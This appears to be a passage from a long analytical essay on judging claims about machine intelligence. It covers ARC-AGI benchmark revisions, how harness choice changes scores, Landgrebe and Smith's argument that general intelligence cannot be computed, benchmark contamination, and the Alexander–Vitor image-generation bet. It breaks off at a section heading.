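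The small network casts doubt on Chollet's first claim. Its developers designed it around the puzzles and trained it only on ARC data, including altered copies of the training examples. It is a narrow program, much as Deep Blue was, and it scores only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-1 was supposed to be the task on which developers couldn't gain skill through this kind of design and training, so the result is a problem for the claim even though Chollet could say that they did exactly what he had warned people would do. ARC Prize accepts in its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable once training data targets them.

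Even a system that hasn't memorized the answers might find the right output without learning the rule in a form it can reuse. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes testing whether a solver can apply the rule it inferred to closely related tasks. For instance, a solver that has learned the falling rule should be able to pick out the one grid in a set that breaks it.

### How o3 was supposed to work

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet called o3's result surprising and important, and credited the model with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown. He could easily have dismissed the result because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

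Before answering, o3 writes out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language. Chollet supposed that it searches among many possible chains, using a language model to estimate which are promising. He regarded each chain as a program written in words, and so described o3 as doing program search.

OpenAI had published very little about how the model worked, and other researchers disagreed with him. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI suggested o3 and its predecessor o1 might each be a single language model producing text in the usual way. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described o1 as "just an LLM trained with RL", meaning a large language model trained further with reinforcement learning.

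Chollet concluded that o3 does program synthesis largely because it solved the puzzles. If the puzzles require program synthesis and o3 solves them, then o3 does program synthesis. That inference is valid, but it can't also support its own premise that the puzzles require program synthesis. The premise predates o3's result by at least two months, since ARC Prize published a post called "How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis" in October 2024.

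He had one piece of evidence besides the score. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, an article about his post, quotes him arguing that a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens because the search has to explore so many paths. But a model that independently wrote many long attempts and gave its most common answer would also use tens of millions of tokens. OpenAI could have tested the two explanations by allowing o3 one chain of thought per puzzle, with no branching or choosing between attempts.

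Even that test would leave the meaning of "program" unclear. If any series of written steps counts as one, every model that solves a puzzle by writing out steps has synthesized a program, and no such model can falsify the claim. The meaning of "language model" matters too. Chollet thought that language models needed something else, which is wrong if o3 is a language model with more training but right if OpenAI had added a separate search procedure. He took the result as confirming his view before anyone outside OpenAI could tell which was the case.

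ARC Prize has continued to draw lessons of this kind. ARC Prize (2025) credited its benchmark with identifying "AI reasoning systems" in 2024 and demonstrating "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its own answer, in 2025. It added that refinement *is* intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, goes further. It concludes from the success of hybrid systems that high scores require representations built from reusable parts and learning how to learn. The winning systems have these features, but that doesn't show that a system without them would lose.

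Case and Danger deliberately left neural networks out of the program they describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, although nearly everyone else was using them. The program solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, a result they consider on par with the three best private scores of 2025. Cognizant's system is a neural network that produces answer grids without first writing a program. Neither system comes close to the best current scores, but a claim about what the puzzles require has to cover both of them as well as the prizewinners.

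### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid and a few permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the 2025 competition, said that success would require new abilities, including exploration, planning, memory and working out what the goal is.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

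score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it scores 25%. If it takes 200, it scores 1%, so trying everything is a poor strategy. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game was solved by at least one human tester. OpenAI estimated from the recorded games that the average tester would score only 48% on the public set by the official formula. One reason is that the formula's baseline, as The Decoder reported at launch, was the second-best of ten first-time players.

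In September, ARC Prize itself described the baseline differently, as the median number of actions among players who finished the level (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The choice of baseline can change a score substantially. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a model that took 40 would score 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median. Anyone comparing scores from different months needs to know whether the baseline stayed the same.

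### One model, two scores

On the day of its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The games and the model were the same, but the software around the model managed its memory differently.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and a feature called compaction condenses the record when it grows too long. Astra used fewer tokens and finished sooner with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. So the method of carrying information forward seems to matter more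 than how hard the model thinks about each move.

The dispute began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

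ARC Prize had a good reason for being strict about harnesses. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence behind the first score came from the people who built the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99% from a harness that makes models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened in the game, and use it to plan. The result is self-reported, and the harness supplies a method for modeling these games, which is much of what ARC Prize wanted to test.

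In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all of a company's customers can use, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

By that rule, the 99.9% is the better test of whether an AI system can learn a new skill as efficiently as a person. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. People who compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, as TNW admits it did at first, were using scores from two different tests. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

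A reasonable argument for the lower figure is that ARC Prize had listed memory among the abilities the games require, so a harness that manages memory might be supplying part of what the test was meant to measure. The foundation also believes that a future AGI, or artificial general intelligence, should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and people have never had to play under those conditions. Human testers could try a similar setup in which a different person makes each move of a new game, using only the screen and notes left by earlier players. If their scores fell as sharply as Astra's, the Standard harness would be measuring something that ordinary human intelligence doesn't supply either.

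The higher score also came with less information about how Astra reached it. ARC Prize could read Astra's notes, in which the model tracked objects and planned moves in a compact notation of its own, and took them as evidence that it builds symbolic models of the games. Researchers could test this by altering a coordinate in the notes and checking whether the next move changes to match. They can't run this test on the private reasoning that the adapter carries forward, because OpenAI doesn't show it to them.

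### Judging the replacements

By the standard used for the earlier cases, a legitimate revision is made openly, has a reason independent of the counterexample, and leads to a new prediction that could fail. ARC Prize made all the ARC-AGI replacements openly, giving each one a new version number and continuing to report scores for the old versions.

ARC-AGI-2 looks most like a response to a counterexample, since it came out three months after o3's result and targeted the heavy computation behind it. In its favor, the 2019 paper already had a section on weaknesses and future refinements, and a definition based on efficiency had always made the amount of computation relevant. Chollet also risked being wrong by forecasting, in his post on o3, that the model might score below 30% on the new version even with heavy computation. In partial testing, o3 scored about 4% at a lower-compute setting,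 which supports the forecast, though the high-compute setting was the harder test of it.

The case for ARC-AGI-3 is stronger. The foundation released a preview in the summer of 2025, when no system had come close to beating ARC-AGI-2. In its review of that year, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-2 "undefeated" and announced that its successor was in development. The new version still measured learning efficiency, now by counting actions. ARC Prize had also expected people to remain more efficient than models even when models solved the games. But Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and the foundation reported that its expectation had been wrong.

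ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI, and here the accusation of moving goalposts is strongest. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described ARC-AGI-3 as the foundation's alarm for true AGI. Five months later, Astra had a nearly perfect score, and ARC Prize said it had made clear at launch that this would not be proof of AGI. The description of the test as an alarm was Semafor's paraphrase, and the article also reported Chollet's more modest statement that rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI. The foundation still holds that view and calls Astra's result a major milestone. But the foundation put "AGI" in the test's name, so it is unsurprising that people expect a system that passes to have it.

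*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a different criticism, that Chollet's approach ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles. Some evidence supports this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his results can't show what Anthropic used.

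Other people expect good tests to stop being useful eventually and see no bad faith in replacing them. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026, Alberto remarked that if the trend on the chart continued, ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year, like the versions before it. He also wondered whether its low scores would prove a passing curiosity. According to Faisal, the best Standard score in early December was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter.

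### Running out of easy tasks

Chollet wrote in his post on o3 that people will know AGI has arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". The replacements would end at that point. By this criterion, a new version doesn't move the goalposts, and each one that current models fail shows that AGI has not yet arrived.

Under this criterion, one task that most people find easy and every AI system finds hard is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived. But if designers find no such task this year, they might still find one next year. They can only put a limit on how common such tasks are. Suppose they draw 100 tasks at random from a large collection of tasks people find easy, and a system solves them all. If the system failed at 3% or more of the collection, it would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about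 0.048. This result doesn't limit the failure rate on tasks outside the collection, and ARC Prize's designers look for the rare tasks that would be missing from it.

The criterion also has to specify which tasks count. Tying a shoelace is easy for most people and hard for a program without hands, so unless the criterion excludes tasks that need a body, an AI system could reason better than any person and still fail it. "Hard for AI" also has to be defined for a particular harness and budget, since the same games were nearly trivial for Astra with one harness and fairly difficult with the other.

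Even if all of this were settled, the end point would still depend on the tasks being easy for ordinary people. ARC-AGI-3 met that condition reasonably well, because its roughly 500 human testers were members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation hopes to release in early 2027, focuses on what its organizers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas, which most people can rarely produce on demand. If the new tasks are also hard for ordinary people, a machine's failure at them won't show that Chollet's end point is still ahead, and ARC Prize will need a different reason to say that it is.

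## The claim that general intelligence is beyond any computable model

Chollet expects designers to run out of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, believe this will never happen. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argued that for mathematical reasons no computer can equal human intelligence. They revised the book in 2025 and defended its argument again in October 2026.

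### Three premises

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) condenses the argument to three premises:

1. To build a general intelligence, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. That kind of system is complex.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists seven features of complex systems. Their parts and boundaries change, the parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps them from reaching equilibrium, their relation to their surroundings keeps changing, and small differences can grow into large ones. They are also non-ergodic, which is the feature that matters most in the 2026 defense. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems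 with "logic systems", whose behavior people can capture in explicit equations.

Simon also finds a second argument for the conclusion. People live among complex systems, such as the weather and the stock market, and a machine could cope with these only by modeling them, which it can't do.

The book makes the necessity claim that general intelligence requires a complexity no program can have. The claim is strict because the book bases it on "a priori reasons of mathematics". A single program with general intelligence would refute it.

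### When averages mislead

A process is non-ergodic if the average over many cases differs from what happens to a single case over time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. If players start with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents. The average over past players is therefore a bad guide to how a new player will do.

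Landgrebe and Smith argue that a trained machine learning program is guaranteed to do well on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same mix of situations in the same proportions. They conclude that the guarantee never applies to human life, because it keeps producing new situations.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but it doesn't follow from the gamble, whose odds never change. A program given data from a few hundred rounds could learn both multipliers and correctly predict that nearly everyone will end up poor. The problem they describe would arise only if the casino changed the rules, say by replacing 0.6 with 0.3 after a year. Predictions based on the old records would then be wrong, whether a program or a person made them, but either could detect the change at the first loss. Landgrebe and Smith accept that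 the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. They therefore need a further premise, that real changes follow no pattern a program could learn or adjust to in time.

Another of the book's reasons for pessimism is that the errors of any approximate model grow exponentially. Suppose a driver's estimate of another car's position is off by a millimeter and the error doubles every second. After 20 seconds it exceeds a kilometer. But if she looks again every second and corrects her estimate to within a millimeter, the error never exceeds two millimeters. Coping with traffic depends more on frequent correction than on long-range prediction, and programs can also correct their estimates.

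### Impossible, or beyond present methods?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, grants that current mathematics may be unable to model the brain fully, but he objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that this doesn't rule out future mathematics that could. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof that future mathematics must fail. They say that success would take a discovery greater than calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled out such a discovery.

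Their statements support his reading. Landgrebe told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that people could probably replicate the brain on a computer if they understood how each of its molecules worked, but that they can't write down the equations. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith deny claiming that complex systems are uncomputable once known, and say that the human mind can't create the mathematics to model them as wholes. This is a claim about what people can discover, which is weaker than a claim about what mathematics allows. Landgrebe was already making it within weeks of the first edition, so they didn't retreat to it under pressure. A permanent limit on human discovery would still support their conclusion, but the failure to find the mathematics so far is weak evidence that the limit is permanent.

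Rapaport also objects that a machine need not be perfect to be generally intelligent, because people aren't perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that perfection plays no part in their argument, and that nobody knows how to emulate even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. But Rapaport based his reading on their book, which he quotes as saying that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks.

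Simon objects that a machine could have human-level intelligence without duplicating any particular brain. Scientists can likewise build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though it may be impossible to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument assumes. For coping with hurricanes, computer models are arguably the best tools available, despite their flaws.

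He adds that some programs seem to have the features of complex systems. A neural network's parameters, for instance, keep changing during training and can get stuck in one region of possible settings, which is non-ergodic behavior. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program can imitate a complex system's output but remains a logic system. According to Astral Codex Ten, the book holds that anything a computer executes becomes a process of the computer, which is a logic system. If so, no program could count as complex, whatever its features, and critics could test the claim only by what programs do.

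### What the book said machines would not do

The book names several tasks, which Rapaport quotes with page references.

| Task | Machines today | Does this refute the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Replying suitably to any conversation, taken as a whole | Chatbots converse at length on almost any subject | Not if "any" allows no failures |
| Understanding a pun | Chatbots can explain many puns | Yes, unless understanding takes more than a correct explanation |
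| Responding properly to an urgent cry for help | Chatbots can recognize many emergencies and advise calling for help | Only if occasional failures are acceptable, as they are in people |
| Driving with the reliability of a mathematical proof | Taxis without drivers operate in several cities | No, but human drivers don't meet this standard either |
| Matching people's social and ethical capabilities | Chatbots give moral advice, but there is no agreed test | Unclear until someone defines one |

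*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, so conversation matters most. The first edition came out only a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes. Landgrebe told Dormehl that when customers had asked him to build chatbots, he had said they wouldn't work, which was wrong as a forecast about products. The 2025 edition still has chapters on why machines "will not master" human language and social interaction.

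Whether Landgrebe and Smith, who make this claim, have moved the goalposts depends on what they asked for earlier. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they set aside consciousness and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and hold a dialogue. The machine had to talk about "an open-ended variety of topics" without requiring special effort from the other person. Current chatbots come close to this in writing. Since ChatGPT appeared, however, Landgrebe and Smith have said that chatbots only react to input, understand nothing, and can't meet a person's psychologically demanding needs in conversation. Understanding, at least, is a different requirement from the behavior they asked for in 2019. In their defense, the 2019 paper also included mastering dialogue "in its full generality", which a chatbot that handles most conversations hasn't done.

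One of their reasons for thinking it impossible was that human dialogue varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough examples to train a machine. This argument has become less convincing. The variety would rule out a machine that looks up each conversation in a table, but a network that learns how the parts of sentences combine doesn't need an example of every conversation.

The second edition also adds a discussion of practical intelligence, or knowing how to do things. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith say that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. They made this addition openly, and the claim can be tested, since a robot that learned such skills from recorded human movements would count against it. But if mastering language is sufficient for general intelligence, a machine that mastered it would qualify without any practical skill. They need to say whether they still think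 mastering language is sufficient.

### Could a computer simulate a brain?

In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply to two theoretical objections. One is based on a theorem that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as required over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behavior is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, that real environments have no fixed bounds, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The first answer is correct and is enough to show that the theorem doesn't prove machines can be intelligent, but it doesn't show that they can't be.

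The other objection comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed that a universal computer, which for quantum systems means a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equation governing the brain and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good argument against trying to build an intelligent machine by copying a brain particle by particle, but engineers may be able to build one without doing so.

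They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. The original brain isn't one either. If a person copes without such a model, an exact simulation with the same senses and control over a body would cope too.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Their other reply concerns rising benchmark scores, which many people take as evidence that machines are becoming generally intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith reject much of this performance, arguing that the answers leaked into the training data, the tests were faulty, or developers had optimized for the test.

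SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, and the best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting its results on the benchmark. Its researchers had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because a strong model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training.

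Leaked answers raise scores, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The 59.4% applies only to problems that models tended to fail. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the audit doesn't show how many of the others are flawed.

SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, used privately held code to limit leaks. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models had scored above 70% on the older test. For leaks alone to explain that drop, models would have needed leaked answers to about 61% of the older problems, because solving all of those and 23% of the rest gives a score of about 70% (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.23 ≈ 0.70). Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the gap reflects the harder problems.

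They also cite a study in which researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions and commercial models guessed the missing wording, which is hard to do without having seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no method of detecting contamination that works reliably in all settings. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, the highest score among them is probably due in part to luck.

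These findings justify doubt about particular scores, but a leak can only explain success on problems whose answers already existed, and OpenAI's language model worked on new problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Contamination is an even worse explanation for a correct proof of something nobody had proved when the model was trained, and checking the proof with a program removes most of the worry about faulty grading. Training on thousands of older proofs may have helped, but a student who learns from old proofs and then proves something new has learned mathematics.

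GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are less secure. ARC Prize kept the test games unpublished, but a developer can still train a model on similar ones, and the score depended heavily on the harness.

Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics and small computer games have fixed rules, so success at them is weak evidence about open-ended environments. The same limit applies to evidence for their own view. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, as showing that reasoning models can't cope with what is missing from their training. One of its tests is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. A few lines of ordinary code can solve it, so a model's failure at it can't be due to the complexity that Landgrebe and Smith say no program can handle. Driverless taxis are more relevant to their claim, because traffic involves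 weather, pedestrians and other drivers, and researchers can compare the taxis' accident rates with those of human drivers.

To their credit, they say that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis. They write that the audits weaken the case for machine intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

### What would change their minds

Landgrebe and Smith don't name an observation that would make them give up the claim, but they predict that tests using continually renewed material, kept out of training and resistant to optimization, will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

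Read literally, this claim is false. Lake and Baroni's small network interpreted instructions in an invented language whose grammar they had kept out of its training. Landgrebe and Smith probably mean sequences of a different kind from those in training, and the same network failed completely on some of those. But they don't say how different a sequence has to be, so after any success they could reply that the sequences weren't different enough.

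The same paper also asks whether anyone can design a test that detects reliable performance in changing conditions without becoming a target for optimization. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that no one can. But their prediction was about tests that resist optimization. If no such test can exist, they can treat a machine's failure as support for their view and attribute any success to optimization.

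## What a fair test must fix in advance

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail a kind of test that they doubt anyone can design. A defender who wants a more falsifiable prediction, or a critic who wants a result the defender can't later dismiss, has to agree on the test's terms with the other side before either knows which side the terms will favor. Seven terms matter most.

| What both sides fix | What can happen otherwise |
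|---|---|
| A rule for drawing the tasks | After a success, the defender says she never meant tasks like those |
| A definition of the ingredient that doesn't mention success | Any system that succeeds has the ingredient by definition |
| A way to show absence, tried out on systems that certainly have the ingredient and systems that certainly lack it | The critic treats a failed search as proof, or the defender never accepts that a search has failed |
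| Sealed tasks, permitted tools and a budget | The credit belongs to leaked answers, or to the people who built the harness |
| A pass mark set by people working under the same conditions | The mark rises whenever a machine gets near it |
| A verdict for every outcome, signed by both sides | Each side calls the results it likes decisive and the rest preliminary |
| A judge with no stake in the result | The person who claims the win also marks the answers |

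### Why a score isn't enough

A system can score well on a test without showing how it found the answers. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, compares this to an empty cookie jar, which doesn't show who took the cookies. Abstract reasoning would solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, but other methods might too. He imagines people labeling every grid pattern that fits the test's constraints with the transformation it shows, so that the machine only has to report their labels. He thinks this is plausible because the constraints leave few enough patterns to label. But a 30-by-30 grid in ten colors allows 10⁹⁰⁰ arrangements, so the constraints would have to exclude nearly all of them.

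Solving the puzzles shows abstraction if they require it, but Roitblat doubts that such tasks require what their designers say they do. To settle the question, researchers need evidence of abstraction besides the scores.

Roitblat also answers the charge of moving the goalposts, saying that people who discount a machine's success tacitly recognize that solving a problem doesn't imply general intelligence. That is a good defense for anyone who had allowed beforehand that the problem might be solved without it, but not for someone who had said that only general intelligence could solve it.

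*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a rule that addresses a similar worry: a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can pass it, or if it can't single out a system that has the mechanism. This rule is useful for detecting an ingredient, but it shouldn't be used to choose the tasks in a test of whether that ingredient is necessary. If both sides accept only tasks that no system could pass without a self-model, they have assumed what the defender was supposed to show. So a fair test needs a measure of performance that doesn't exclude systems without the ingredient by design, and a separate measure of the ingredient that those systems must fail.

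Kalaitzidis applies his rule to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. They would compare how many trials machines and people need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that a machine could match people without the live feedback loop between action and environment that he thinks such learning requires. He recommends cutting the feedback and checking whether learning suffers. This is a real test, but he derives the requirement from older theories of learning that, by his own account, the three mention but decline to review. They could fairly object that he has narrowed the requirement on their behalf. Kalaitzidis considers such disagreement "a finding rather than a defect", but the two sides must agree on what they are looking for before a test can begin.

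Failures are as hard to interpret as successes. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between what someone knows and what they manage to do on a given occasion. He argues that a machine may fail for a superficial reason while having the underlying ability, and that researchers should put people and machines under similar constraints before comparing them. In one example, image classifiers give absurd labels to pictures that look like noise to us. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the machine's own list of labels, people could often tell which one the machine had picked, so some of the apparent gap had come from asking people and machines different questions.

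Unequal help can also favor the machine. Roitblat describes a study that compared a language model working alone with doctors who could use the same model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the instructions they gave the model, whereas the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. He thinks the study mostly compared good instructions with hasty ones.

### Five pictures for $100

In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. Such mistakes are failures of compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected ordinary progress to fix them soon. A reader called Vitor replied that such systems lacked "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem seemed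 "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building full AI. They bet $100 on it, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

On 1 June 2025, the best image generator either bettor could access would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions, such as "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". Alexander would win if, for at least three of the descriptions, one or more of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular". The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

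The bet fixed a date, a threshold and a judge, which is more than most debates about AI do, but the threshold was low. Suppose a generator has a 10% chance of getting each picture right. Its chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of doing so for three or more of the five descriptions is about 77%. So a generator that was usually wrong would probably have passed. Vitor noticed soon after betting that the best-of-ten rule was too generous, but thought it would be wrong to pull out.

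In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded with the cat, the llama and the farmer. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he excused a robot that barely looked like a farmer, arguing that the substitution had made the task harder. At the time he called the robots a "not-in-the-original-bet" demand, but in 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to allow them. Both statements could be true, but a dated amendment to the bet would have removed the doubt.

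Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, asked ten raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat. They split five to five over whether a globe on the llama's rump was a bell on its tail, and none thought any robot looked like a farmer. Surge also had people describe the pictures without seeing the original descriptions, which is a useful check because someone who knows what a picture is supposed to show may see it there. In the sample Surge published, nobody described a bell on the llama's tail or mentioned a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim.

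Surge, the judge, had a commercial interest because it sells this kind of evaluation. But its staff called themselves AI optimists and expected future models to succeed, so they had ruled against the side they favored.

| When | Generator | Who judged | Descriptions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1, with one evenly split |
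| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | A reader | 4 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

The result in 2024 depended on a single prompt. Chen (2024), who ran Surge's evaluation, explains in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that two pictures of the astronaut came close. In one, the fox seemed to float beside the astronaut instead of being held. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but a person describing the picture mistook the lipstick for a cherry. If either picture had passed, DALL-E 3 would have met the threshold. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had wrongly expected success, giving a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023.

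Judges still disagreed in late 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* counted four descriptions as passes for Google's Imagen 3, while Alexander counted three. Three would have been enough to win, but Alexander had no outside grader and let the bet run. On the agreed date, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern ruled for Alexander, accepting a slightly orange basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

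### What the bet left open

Vitor's forecast failed, but the bet didn't test the reason behind it, which was that these pictures require an internal world model. Nobody had agreed on what a world model was, and nobody looked for one inside GPT-4o, so Vitor could still say that the generator must have acquired one. Alexander says that the machine progressed from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that we call it real understanding when the patterns are as deep as those people can match. On his view, any success is deeper pattern matching. The bet couldn't separate the two explanations because it measured only performance.

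In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus agrees that Alexander won and that the technology has improved, but he rejects Alexander's conclusion and denies that the technology has mastered compositionality. He points out that the descriptions had been public for three years and might have entered the training data, and that GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a scene with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear.

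Marcus had written in June 2022, the month of the bet, that the question was whether the general phenomenon would persist, not whether particular descriptions would keep failing. This weakens the charge that he later moved the goalposts. That September, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) complained that Alexander had used five items, allowed ten attempts at each and tried several generators. He compared the result to a few coin flips, which was a little unfair, since a program that ignored the description would hardly ever draw the right scene by luck. But his alternative, Winoground, was a better test. It has 1,600 items that require matching pictures to captions containing the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90%, and no model its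 designers tested did much better than chance.

In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander conceded that Marcus had made sensible points about how confident to be after five examples, and maintained only that the pictures were "some evidence". The bet would have caused less trouble if it had been worded that way from the start.

Marcus has predicted that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, so he and Alexander could define "easy" as six failures in an hour. They would also need a human comparison. Alexander admits that GPT-4o can't handle a really elaborate description, but suspects that a person who had heard it only once would also get something wrong. People could draw from the same descriptions under the same conditions, and an independent person could search both sets of pictures for mistakes. The prediction would then be about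 how people and machines differ rather than how hard someone is prepared to look for mistakes.

### Predictions that both sides signed

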